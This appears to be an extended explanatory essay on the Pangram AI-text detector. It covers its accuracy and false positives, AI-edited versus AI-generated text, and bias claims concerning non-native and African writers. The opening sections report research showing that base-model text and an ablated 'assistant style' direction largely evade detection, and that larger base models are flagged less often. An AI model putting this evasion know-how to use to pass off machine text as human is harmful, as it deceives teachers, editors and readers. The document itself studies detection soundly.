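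The altered assistants still wrote much better than base models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their fluency 0.76 points below that of the normal assistants on a five-point scale, while base models were 1.69 points below. For relevance, the gaps were 0.74 and 2.82 points. One of the paper's authors also rated 60 pairs of texts without knowing which model had written which, and the differences were in the same direction. So low quality can't fully explain why these texts pass as human.

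The altered texts are often just plainer. In one example, an assistant's article about a student news programme opened like a headline and ended with a discussion question. The altered version left out the question and described in ordinary sentences what the programme would cover. But the alteration can also make the writing worse. An essay on traditional Chinese values lost its academic tone and became less grammatical, so the direction seems to carry some of the assistant's skill as well as its style.

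Removing the direction cut Pangram's rate by 6 points for Tulu-3-8B and 73 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assistant, though both come from the same base model. They differ only in post-training, so the recipe must affect whether a single direction captures the style. Anand and colleagues also tested Tulu at earlier stages. After it had trained only on example answers, removing the direction lowered the rate by 12 to 59 points, depending on the genre. After later training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers, the effect nearly vanished in every genre except news. Pangram still flagged 99% of the finished model's texts, so the style had not gone away. Perhaps the later training spread it over several directions. However, OLMo did not follow this pattern, and the researchers say they can't tell from their comparison which part of post-training is responsible.

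### Pangram's own explanation

Aerts calls AI detection a problem of author identification, and Pangram doesn't describe its product as a test for machine origin in any deep sense. Writing a sentence involves thousands of small decisions, many of them unconscious, and a language model counts as a single author whose decisions form a recognisable pattern. Assistants in particular are trained to be helpful and clear, and these preferences become so ingrained that they are hard to suppress.

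This account fits the experiments well. An assistant gets most of its writing style from post-training, while a base model has no single style because it adapts to whatever text it continues. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that Pangram's co-founder Emi acknowledged in August 2026 that base-model text is outside the detector's scope.

The label "human" is false when a base model wrote the text, and users who haven't read the company's research have no reason to suspect that "AI" means "assistant".

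Pangram at first missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts in *Hitting a Moving Target*, even though GPT-5.4 is a post-trained assistant like any other. A detector of post-training in general should have caught them. Pangram had more likely learned the habits of particular assistants, in effect treating them as separate authors. Those habits are usually similar enough for Pangram to recognise a new assistant.

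In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*, Spero says that models are far more uniform than people, which helps explain why detection works at all. Millions of people may use the same assistant, and in Aerts's sense their texts all have the same author. Spero also calls the classifier a black box. It picks up on patterns in how a model organises a document, and the company doesn't fully understand them. "Style" here therefore includes structure as well as word choice and grammar.

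No fixed list of features defines the style. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) used texts by seven assistants, in four genres, with six ways of phrasing the request, and trained a small classifier on each single combination. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the kind of text they had trained on and substantially worse on other kinds. The researchers then tested whether 80 linguistic features could explain the drop in performance. Some features, such as how often the passive voice appeared or the share of short sentences, tracked the drop closely in particular settings, but none did so in all of them. Pangram is far larger and trains on much more varied text, so it should generalise better, but the study gives good reason to doubt that all assistants share one telltale feature.

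### Newer detectors and larger base models

The May 2026 experiments were limited to models that are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters in the broader study, and included no frontier models. Nearly all the texts continued a short human-written opening. The experiments also used an older version of Pangram than the current one, probably 3.2 or earlier, since Masrour and colleagues released version 3.3 on May 13.

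Dhingra and Pruthi repeated the basic test in September with Pangram 4. Each base model continued 30 openings written by Claude Opus 5, and the researchers ran Pangram on one continuation per opening. The continuations were typically about 250 words long.

| Base model | Texts labelled AI or Mixed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 |
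| OLMo-2-32B | 1 |

For comparison, Pangram 4 flagged essentially all the stories and health answers that Opus 5 wrote by itself. The gap between base models and assistants therefore persists after the change of version, and it doesn't depend on human-written openings.

Pangram 4 flagged 10 of the 30 texts from Llama-3-8B, the base model that had looked almost perfectly human in May. The new version may be better at recognising base models, but the AI-written openings could also have contributed. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

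The larger models were harder for Pangram to detect. If this continues at larger sizes, Pangram would almost never detect text from the base version of a frontier model. Outsiders can rarely check this, because frontier developers seldom release their base models. But developers increasingly mix AI-written text into pre-training data, and a base model that has learned from enough assistant prose will sometimes write like an assistant, which makes it easier to detect. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect that this is why Pangram flagged Qwen most often.

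A base model may also write like a chatbot when the context calls for it. Dhingra and Pruthi gave the OLMo-2-32B base model two examples and had it write short stories. Pangram 4 classified 11% of the resulting text as AI on average. When the model answered health questions, again after two examples, the figure was 85%. The example health answers presumably read like a chatbot's, and a base model continues in the style it is given. Since the same model wrote both sets of text, machine origin can't explain the difference, and Pangram's verdicts seem to have depended on the style.

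Machine origin might still leave traces apart from this style. Most systems prevent a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, while people use such words fairly often. *The Truncation Blind Spot* found that, for five open models, 8% to 18% of the words people chose were outside the usual limits. Text generated under such limits lacks those words, whether it comes from a base model or an assistant. But Anand and colleagues used the same limits for both kinds of model, and Pangram flagged one kind ten times as often as the other, so it can't be relying mainly on this trace. In a small test by Dhingra and Pruthi, removing the limit for OLMo-2-7B did not lower the number of texts Pangram flagged.

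### Why the inference usually works

Pangram measures a style and infers an origin from it. The inference is reliable as long as almost all text in that style comes from machines and machines rarely write in any other style. The second condition largely holds today because people who want a machine to write something use assistants. Those are what companies sell, and few people have ever used a base model. Those who try one will find it hard to get usable text. When Dhingra and Pruthi had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge stories for coherence, it accepted all of those by Opus 5 and only 7% of those by the OLMo-2-32B base model.

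A rough calculation shows how little base models matter for ordinary screening. Let *b* be the share of AI texts that come from base models, and use Pangram's detection rates from May:

$$\text{share of AI texts caught} = (1-b) \times 98.5\% + b \times 9.2\%$$

Pangram would catch 98.5% of AI texts if all of them came from assistants, 97.6% if one in 100 came from a base model, and 89.6% if one in ten did. Among AI-written student essays or product reviews, the share from base models is probably below one in 100. A detector trained on assistant text is therefore a good tool for estimating how much of the web is machine-written, even though it would miss most of the output of a large base model.

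The calculation is much less reassuring about a single text whose writer wanted to avoid detection. That writer may have chosen a model because its prose lacks the assistant style, so the share of base models among all AI texts is weak evidence of which model the writer used.

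## AI-assisted text and the difference between wording and ideas

Many people now write with a language model's help, and neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result well. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to change text the user had supplied. The wording of such a text may come from the model while the ideas come from the person.

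### Four cases

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation. Its prose is the words used to say it. Either can come from a person or a model:

| | Human words | AI words |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | A diary entry; a dictated letter; an essay with corrected spelling | A chatbot's translation or full rewrite of someone's essay |
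| **AI ideas** | A story that a person writes from a model's outline | An essay that a chatbot writes from a one-line request |

Dictated text counts as human wording only if the software transcribes the speech as spoken. Some dictation apps also use a language model to tidy the sentences, and with enough tidying the words are no longer the speaker's. Grammar correction keeps nearly all of the writer's words, while a full rewrite replaces them. Translation is harder to classify because a model that translates a Chinese essay into English produces all of the English wording, but the content is still the author's.

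Researchers don't agree on which AI-assisted text should count as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that detection research has no shared understanding of which uses of AI are harmful, so each dataset is built with its own criteria, which are sometimes unstated. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their benchmarks change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these texts.

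### How EditLens measures editing

When a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, every word has a single author and a detector can look for the boundary, but there is no such boundary when a chatbot rewrites the person's paragraph. Thai and colleagues designed EditLens for rewritten text and presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Pangram has used the method since version 3.0, released in December 2025.

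The researchers started with reviews, news stories, educational web pages and short fiction, all written before ChatGPT. They collected 303 editing instructions, from fixing the grammar to adding vivid detail, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply them. The edited texts, unedited human texts and synthetic mirrors made up 60,000 training examples. The dataset, including the test texts, cost about $530.

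Nobody had to grade the edits by hand. The researchers had the source of every edited text, so they could calculate a label by comparing the two. One of their measures uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine distance *d* between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. In the simplest version of EditLens, the label is

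$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 0.03 \\ (d - 0.03)/0.12 & \text{if } 0.03 < d < 0.15 \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0.15 \end{cases}$$

Take a short complaint about a bicycle. The texts and distances here are invented:

> **Source:** I recieved the bike on Monday and the brakes dont work. The shop says its my fault, which is a bit rich because I hadn't even ridden it yet.

> **Light edit (*d* = 0.01):** I received the bike on Monday and the brakes don't work. The shop says it's my fault, which is a bit rich because I hadn't even ridden it yet.

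> **Heavier edit (*d* = 0.09):** I received the bike on Monday, only to discover that the brakes were not working. The shop insists that I am at fault, which is frustrating given that I had not yet had a chance to ride it.

The light edit changes three of 29 words, but its distance is below 0.03, so its label is 0, the same as for text no model has touched. The heavier edit's label is (0.09 − 0.03)/0.12 = 0.5.

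Thai and colleagues chose the lower cut-off by inspecting edits and deciding which were too small to affect authorship. They set the upper cut-off where it best separated the most heavily edited human texts from synthetic mirrors. Both ends of the scale are therefore partly a matter of definition. Text in which a model has only fixed three typos is labelled human in the detector's training examples, so a writer whose text passes after such edits hasn't fooled the detector. A person's text that a model has changed beyond the upper cut-off gets the same label as text the model wrote entirely.

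A second measure, soft n-grams, is the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the source. It counts additions as editing, but not simple cuts. Pangram 4 uses it to decide which training texts count as AI-assisted.

The label needs the source, which a teacher or editor doesn't have. EditLens therefore learns to predict the label from the edited text alone. The best possible prediction is an average:

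$$f^*(y) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, y) \mid Y = y]$$

Here *y* is the submitted text, *X* is its unknown source, and Δ is the amount of change between them. Suppose two students submit identical paragraphs. One gave a chatbot a full draft to edit, so the label is 0.25, while the other typed a one-line request, so the label is 1. The detector has to give both students the same score, and if the two histories are equally common, the best score is 0.625. Better training can't remove this limit, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two students.

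On the researchers' own test set, EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. GPTZero classified 74.7% correctly, and the version of Pangram available at the time, which had no AI-assisted class, classified 73.0% correctly. The EditLens score also seems to respond specifically to AI wording, not to editing in general. A single AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of an AI text by 0.05. When human experts edited AI text, the score fell by 0.33 on average.

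AI-edited text was still the hardest class to recognise. The title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests that this is because models leave a regular pattern of style when they write but not when they edit. Individual words can still reveal AI editing. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

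A single score also can't show how the editing is spread across a text. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the score as the product of scope (how much of the text the model changed) and intensity (how strongly it changed those parts). A score of 0.2 could mean that a model completely rewrote a fifth of an essay (0.2 × 1) or lightly changed all of it (1 × 0.2). A teacher might well allow the light changes but forbid the complete rewrite.

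### The AI-assisted and Mixed labels in practice

Pangram (2025) divided AI assistance into two levels when it introduced version 3.0. Light assistance covered spelling and grammar fixes, updated phrasing, translation and readability changes. Moderate assistance covered added details, changes of tone, restructuring and rewriting in a different style. Text that a model had drafted and a person then edited could still count as fully AI-generated. Spero wrote that defining the exact lines was "more of an art than a science".

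Pangram illustrated the levels with a critic's paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. After ChatGPT cleaned it up for a literary journal, the paragraph scored 0.52 and was labelled lightly edited. A version with more vibrant language scored 0.79 and was labelled moderately edited. A version in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 and was labelled fully AI, although it was also a rewrite of the critic's paragraph.

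Pangram sometimes rates translated text as more than lightly edited, even though its definitions class translation as light editing. In November 2025 it published its scores for the peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. One reviewer had used a language model to smooth the English, and Pangram rated all of their reviews as human. Another had written five reviews in Chinese and had GPT translate them. Pangram rated one lightly edited, two moderately and two heavily. The reviewer was not surprised and still felt they had reviewed responsibly. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged only about one in 600 academic texts that had been through Google Translate, so conventional translation software may leave fewer traces of AI editing.

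The evidence on grammar correction conflicts. Pangram ran 197 human texts through nine of the standard edits in Grammarly, a writing assistant. Pangram reported that texts edited only to fix mistakes scored close to human text, while texts edited to add detail scored much higher. But Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a language model made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the content. They reduced Pangram's labels to AI and human, so the comparison with the Grammarly scores is inexact. A model may also change more than it was asked to. In either case, a student's essay may still be flagged after a chatbot fixes the grammar.

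The results also depend heavily on the detector's version. Pangram 3.3.2 labeled 5.5% of heavily AI-edited student essays Mixed, and Pangram 4 labeled 55% of them Mixed. Mixed is the best available label for a human essay that a model has reworked throughout, so the change looks like progress. How much it helps students depends on whether the older version labeled the other essays human, which would have missed the editing, or AI, which would have implied that the student wrote nothing. Mixed still doesn't distinguish a reworked essay from one in which a student and a chatbot wrote alternate paragraphs.

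### Writers who supply only the thoughts

On September 13, 2026, the investor David Sacks posted a long tweet about slowing down AI development. Readers ran it through Pangram, which labelled it entirely AI-generated, and Sacks replied that such detectors were bogus. The programmer Armin Ronacher found the reaction familiar, and notes in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often have posts labelled 100% AI that don't feel AI-written to them.

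Ronacher then tried to recreate the tweet. He used a language model to help turn it into a list of points and had Claude Opus 5 write a new version from the list. Pangram rated the new version 100% AI, as expected. He then rewrote it by hand, paragraph by paragraph, until no sentence was the same, and used a language model only to fix typos at the end.

Comparing the three texts helps explain why writers and detectors disagree. On the companies' motives, the list of points included little more than the claim that slowing down wasn't purely altruistic and served a commercial interest. Opus 5 expanded this into an argument that a slowdown would repair profit margins, ease the price war, steady the story told to investors about capital spending, spread the cost of equipment over more years, and hurt smaller companies that copy the leaders. A writer who had supplied only the original point might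 agree with the whole paragraph and feel that it expressed their own view, even though the model had come up with most of the reasons.

The rewrite has the opposite problem, because Ronacher chose the words but kept four of the model's five reasons, dropping the one about equipment costs and adding a mention of upcoming stock market listings. That paragraph is mostly AI ideas in human words, though its general claim came from a person. So all four cases can occur in one document, and a writer may not notice the change from one to another.

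### Stories assembled from human sentences

Frankentexts, named after Frankenstein's creature, are another case in which the author of a text didn't write most of its words. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) gave language models a story premise and many random paragraphs from published books. The models had to build a coherent story mostly from text copied word for word from the books, adding only what was needed to connect the pieces.

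Gemini 2.5 Pro copied about 75% of its text on average. Pangram labelled 59% of these stories human, and 72% when the model had more paragraphs to choose from, but none of the model's ordinary stories. Pangram labelled 79% of GPT-5's stories human, but another model judged only 42% of them coherent, compared with 81% of Gemini's. These tests date from 2025, before Pangram 4 began to label individual tokens.

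The "human" label may not have been a mistake. People wrote three quarters of the words, and a detector that classifies wording should recognise them as human. But none of those people wrote the story. The model chose the fragments, put them in order and determined the plot. The most accurate label for the wording would be Mixed, with each copied passage marked as human. That label would still leave out the model's main contribution and the copying, though a plagiarism checker might catch the copying.

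### A detector for ideas

IdeaLens is meant to identify whether a document's ideas came from a human or an AI, regardless of which wrote the words. Nobody has a large collection of texts labelled this way, so Rajendhran and colleagues took a million web documents that Pangram 3.3.2 had classified as human or AI and assumed that the ideas in each came from the same source as the words.

Language models then reduced each document to an outline that lists each passage's role and briefly describes its content. For example, the outline of one op-ed begins by recounting a Treasury announcement and then evaluates the market's reaction. Another model paraphrased the training outlines to remove wording left over from the original documents. The researchers trained IdeaLens to predict Pangram's label from the outline alone, and trained a control, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with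 the same labels.

In one test, GPT-5.6 models wrote new documents from plans based on existing ones. The plans ranged from a bare topic to a complete outline. When the source was human-written, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents written from a bare topic but only 6.8% of those written from a complete outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from a complete outline, which is correct for the wording because a model wrote it. When the source was AI-written, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer plans alone don't explain the drop.

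In the reverse case, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them and Pangram 4 flagged 8%, probably because of character names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara. The stories that IdeaLens classified as human mostly followed their outlines, but the writers had added events or details about the fictional world. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable because the writers contributed ideas too.

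IdeaLens tends to associate relevant details, drawbacks and limits with human ideas. A human camera review mentioned that the battery hatch can't be opened on a tripod, while an AI review praised a speaker for "premium audio fidelity", which could be said of almost any speaker. People and models do differ in the kinds of things they say, but IdeaLens has no information about how an idea originated. It could mistake a person who writes in enthusiastic generalities for a model, although it flagged only one in 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT. Its only two labels are human and AI, which make little sense for ideas that came out of a long conversation between the two.

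Other researchers are also trying to separate ideas from wording. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector that uses the structure of a text's argument to identify its creator and the style of smaller units to identify its editor. The best general-purpose models can now assess ideas and wording separately about as well as specialised detectors.

### Whether "AI-generated" is a fair description

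In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, the newspaper's opinion editor, argued that what matters is whether an op-ed reflects its author's original argument, and that nobody could doubt this one did, as Rajendhran and colleagues recount.

The blogger Jack Whitcomb takes the opposite view. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (2026), he does not object to people enjoying AI writing but considers it fraud to present it as one's own. On this view, the fraud remains even when the ideas are one's own, because a byline is a claim about who wrote the piece.

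Bylines have never reliably shown who wrote a piece, though. Speechwriters and assistants have long drafted op-eds for prominent people, and Pangram would label such an op-ed human even if the named author had written none of it. Gigot's standard is close to the one readers already tolerate for human ghostwriters. Whitcomb's argument is stronger for personal essays and fiction, where readers care a lot about who chose the words.

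Gigot's defence takes the origin of the argument for granted, but a writer's agreement with every sentence doesn't establish where the argument came from. A model that turns a short request into an op-ed also chooses reasons, examples and qualifications, as Opus 5 did for Ronacher. IdeaLens classified the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated too, with a score of 98.3% against a threshold of 86.3%. The researchers warn that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it.

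When a model has put a person's thoughts into its own words, "AI-generated" is a fair description of the wording but not of the thinking. Pangram says that it can't infer where an idea came from, though Spero blurred the point by telling CJR that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human". In the case of the reviewer who wrote in Chinese, the conference most needs to know whether a person read the paper and formed a judgement of it, and the label doesn't show that. "AI-worded" would be more accurate. Writers who want credit for the ideas can show the notes or draft they gave the model, but Gigot offered no such evidence for Druckenmiller.

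## How often human writing is flagged

Some writers whose work Pangram flags insist that they didn't use a language model, and there is usually no way to check this for a single recent text. The overall false positive rate is much easier to measure, using texts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Hardly anyone used a language model for ordinary writing before then, so a flag on one of these texts is almost certainly a mistake.

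Teachers can test how often a detector flags human writing by running it on old coursework. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* used reading responses from a course on digital communication, and Pangram classified all 278 responses from before ChatGPT as human.

False positives are harder to measure on newer texts because AI may have helped write them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of published papers. Neither tool flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these flags could be false positives, but many researchers now use chatbots to polish their abstracts, so the paper rightly doesn't count the flags as confirmed errors. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of 9,687 trusted human documents, but they also note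 that measured false positive rates rise on newer text.

People who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write more like it. Old texts, such as those from 2019, can't show how often a detector flags what these people write now.

### Error rates on older texts

A detector can make no errors on a sample and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 278 student responses are therefore consistent with any rate up to about 1.1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, which is consistent with any rate up to 1.5%. That upper limit is more than 300 times the rate Pangram advertises for version 4. Kharisma calculates that confirming the advertised rate would take about 73,000 human texts with no errors.

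The table gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit each sample reasonably well. It includes results from a study of university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so humans wrote nearly all the essays from the first three years.

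| Detector | Human texts | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | English web pages (company's test) | 41 of 1,000,000 | 0.0041% | 0.0029–0.0056% | Utomo |
| Pangram 4 | Older web pages | 2 of 20,100 | 0.010% | 0.001–0.036% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| Pangram 4 | Web pages from April 2019 | 0 of 10,000 | 0% | 0–0.03% | Rajendhran and colleagues |
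| Pangram 3.3 | Academic writing (company's test) | about 13 of 62,971 | 0.02% | 0.01–0.04% | Masrour and colleagues |
| Pangram 3.3 | Poetry (company's test) | about 63 of 12,769 | 0.49% | 0.38–0.63% | Masrour and colleagues |
| Pangram 3.3 | Essays by non-native writers (company's test) | 0 of 91 | 0% | 0–3.3% | Masrour and colleagues |
| Open Pangram model | The same 20,100 older web pages | 1,593 of 20,100 | 7.9% | 7.6–8.3% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
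| GPTZero | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | virtually none | – | – | Isley and colleagues |

Pangram reports an interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050% for its million web pages. The table gives a wider interval, from the standard calculation for 41 errors. Together, the two outside tests of Pangram 4 found 2 errors in 30,100 pages. This result is consistent with the company's figure and makes a rate above about one in 4,000 unlikely for ordinary web pages.

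The open Pangram model, a smaller classifier that anyone can download, did far worse on the same pages, so the commercial model's error rate doesn't apply to it. The open model's errors also depend on the kind of website. It had fewer false positives than one version of Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites.

The low rate in Isley and colleagues' main analysis counts only texts that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, and assigns the most probable label. The main results were qualitatively similar when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI too. But a looser criterion may flag more human essays, so a university that investigates every essay not labelled human can't rely on the low rate. Pangram's low rate in its test of version 4 already counts Mixed verdicts on human texts as errors.

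### Old texts in the training data

Old texts are also the ones a detector is most likely to have trained on. In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender objects to a case study on Pangram's website in which version 4 flagged none of 25,996 student essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection. She argues that perfect results usually point to a fault in the evaluation, such as test texts that were also in the training data.

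Tests on public collections of human writing may understate how often Pangram flags human text. Pangram trains on essays and general web text, and if a collection was part of that training data, hard-negative mining will have already corrected the false positives that the test is meant to find. Pangram warns in its own documentation that outside benchmarks become less trustworthy after their release because developers can easily train on them.

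The best check is to test Pangram on texts it could not have been trained on. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blogger who runs a community for romance readers bought 45 old books with no digital edition on Amazon or the Internet Archive, cut off their spines and scanned them. Pangram divided the 2.88 million words into 8,029 segments and labelled three AI-assisted and one AI-generated. It flagged none of the books' actual prose. The four flags came from the AI software that converted the page images into text, which had invented tables on blank pages, including one in Chinese.

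Segments of the same book are not independent tests, because they share an author's style, which could lead the detector to flag many of them or none. The result is therefore closer to a test of a few dozen authors than of 8,000 separate texts. But if Pangram recognised human writing mainly because it had memorised it, it should have flagged many of these segments.

Whitcomb ran a smaller test of the same kind on two unpublished science fiction novels, written years before ChatGPT, and some recent blog drafts. Pangram flagged nothing in 80,000 words. The admissions essays are also private, though the main results on them are for GPTZero. Memorisation may improve Pangram's score on a public benchmark, but it can't be the main reason for the low false positive rate.

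### Non-native and neurodivergent writers

A detector that rarely flags human writing overall can still flag some group of writers often. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, while the detectors rarely misclassified texts by native speakers. Liang and colleagues attributed this to the low perplexity of second-language writing, which tends to use simpler and more common words.

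A classifier trained on enough non-native essays labelled human can learn that a plain vocabulary is not a sign of AI. Pangram says that its training data include non-native writing, and it reports no false positives on the TOEFL essays.

But those are the 91 essays in the table, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%. They also seem too easy. Emi and colleagues had already reported no errors on them for version 3.1, yet the documentation for version 3.3 lists fewer false positives on non-native English as an improvement. Pangram was probably still making mistakes that the 91 essays didn't reveal.

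The outside evidence is encouraging but limited. Kharisma cites a study from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in which Pangram found no AI text in 40 human papers by second-language writers, a sample too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 7%. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero was more likely to wrongly flag international applicants or people who had taken an English test. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines 13 open detectors on non-native academic writing. Ten of them rely on token probabilities, as the older tools did, and Pangram is not among the 13, so we can infer little about Pangram from the results.

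PERSUADE is the only large sample. Pangram reports that it flagged no essays by students still learning English, by disabled students or by any other subgroup. Version 4 therefore seems unlikely to be strongly biased against non-native writers, but a small bias could have gone unnoticed if some of these essays were in the training data.

There is even less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI. It also says that Turnitin responded to the 2023 finding by stating that its own false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

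### The dispute over African writers

In 2026 the argument about bias spread to African fiction. Publishers had reportedly offered the Nigerian writer Jerry Falade more than $2 million for a debut crime novel before Falade's agents withdrew it, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. In October, the writer Vauhini Vara argued in The Atlantic that a language model had written Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter", which had won the Caine Prize for African writing. Kundizeza published a response.

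Timi Olagunju defends Falade in *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, published in the Pan African Review. Schools in former British colonies taught generations of students a formal English that values correctness and structure. A Nigerian graduate may write "whilst" or "kindly", and a lawyer in Lagos may use long, balanced sentences to sound serious. Olagunju fears that editors and detectors will mistake this careful English for a machine's. Olang' (2025), in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, had made a similar complaint after a client asked for a rewrite with "a more human touch". Olang' concedes the resemblance, since both Olang' and ChatGPT favour balanced sentences and many transitional phrases.

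Olagunju's evidence about detectors comes from the 2023 study and a 2024 test in which another tool, ZeroGPT, labelled the Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI-generated. Neither involved Pangram, and Olagunju acknowledges that newer tools may perform differently.

The blogger Cremieux used articles from the Pan African Review to test whether Pangram mistakes formal African English for AI writing. If it does, it should also flag articles that the magazine published before chatbots were common. Whitcomb reports that Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024. The share of flagged articles then rose slightly in 2024 and sharply in 2025 and 2026. Spero told Cremieux that Pangram had not trained on the magazine.

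This is good evidence against the claim that Pangram routinely flags educated African prose. But a sample of 150 is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2%, far above the one error in 24,000 that Pangram advertises. The articles are also magazine commentary, so the result may not apply to fiction, which is what Falade and Kundizeza write. Pangram also flags Olagunju's article as entirely AI-generated, but the article is recent, so its date doesn't rule out AI use.

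The check also can't address the other half of the complaint, which is about how people use detectors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one text in 10,000 whoever wrote it, and editors scan every manuscript by African authors but only a tenth of the others. Honest African authors are then ten times as likely to be falsely accused as other honest authors. Bender sees the controversy mainly as a story about racism, in which Black authors have to meet impossible standards of proof and software makes the demand look objective. A false positive rate can't show whether that is true.

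In *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?*, Aromolaran (2026) argues that people debating the allegations are missing a more basic issue, because the African literary scene has yet to rethink its old assumptions about authenticity.

### Short and formulaic texts

Pangram says in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that its detector works best on texts longer than a couple of hundred words, in a genre that is common in training data and leaves room for creativity. From the company's report on version 4, Whitcomb reads a false positive rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words. That is about five times the overall rate for English but still only one in 5,000.

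An anonymous test called *Is Pangram useful?* got much worse results with passages from a translation of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian:

| Minimum length | Passages | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 271 | 13 | 4.8% |
| 40 words | 254 | 5 | 2.0% |
| 50 words | 235 | 7 | 3.0% |
| 60 words | 216 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 80 words | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |

Pangram 4 would not accept the shortest of these passages as input. But passages of at least 50 words were still flagged at about 150 times the rate the company reports for short texts, a difference too large to be due to chance. Aquinas argues in a fixed format of objections and replies, so the genre may contribute to the false positives as much as the length does. The detector's version could also matter.

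Even in the company's own tests, the rate of false positives can vary widely by genre. Version 3.1 wrongly flagged 3.50% of poems, 0.16% of how-to articles and 0.10% of recipes. In version 3.3 these rates fell to 0.49%, 0.04% and 0.02%. A version older than 3.1 wrongly flagged only 0.05% of poems, so unless the company changed the test set, an update raised the false positive rate for poetry 70-fold.

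Kharisma read a few hundred complaints about false positives and found that they cluster more by type of writing than by the writer's skill. A composition teacher who writes comedy reported a 100% AI verdict on writing tightened line by line to fit comic rules, such as the rule of three. Another text passed as human once its author removed the bullets from three bullet points without changing the words. Such reports are hard to verify, but the statistics do have a gap. A commenter quoted by Utomo notes that published error rates describe texts by many different people. If a detector reacts to one author's habit, it may flag most of that author's work, so ten flagged texts by the same person would be far from ten independent pieces of evidence.

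### Freddie deBoer's contradictory verdicts

In July 2026 someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a post from about a year earlier. The accuser pointed to a section of about 300 words on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, which Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that he scanned the section again and got the same result. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled all of it human, also with high confidence. When he cut the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human too.

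The essay is from 2025, so its date can't prove that deBoer wrote it unaided. Either way, Pangram gave opposite verdicts on the same 300 words with high confidence, so at least one verdict was wrong.

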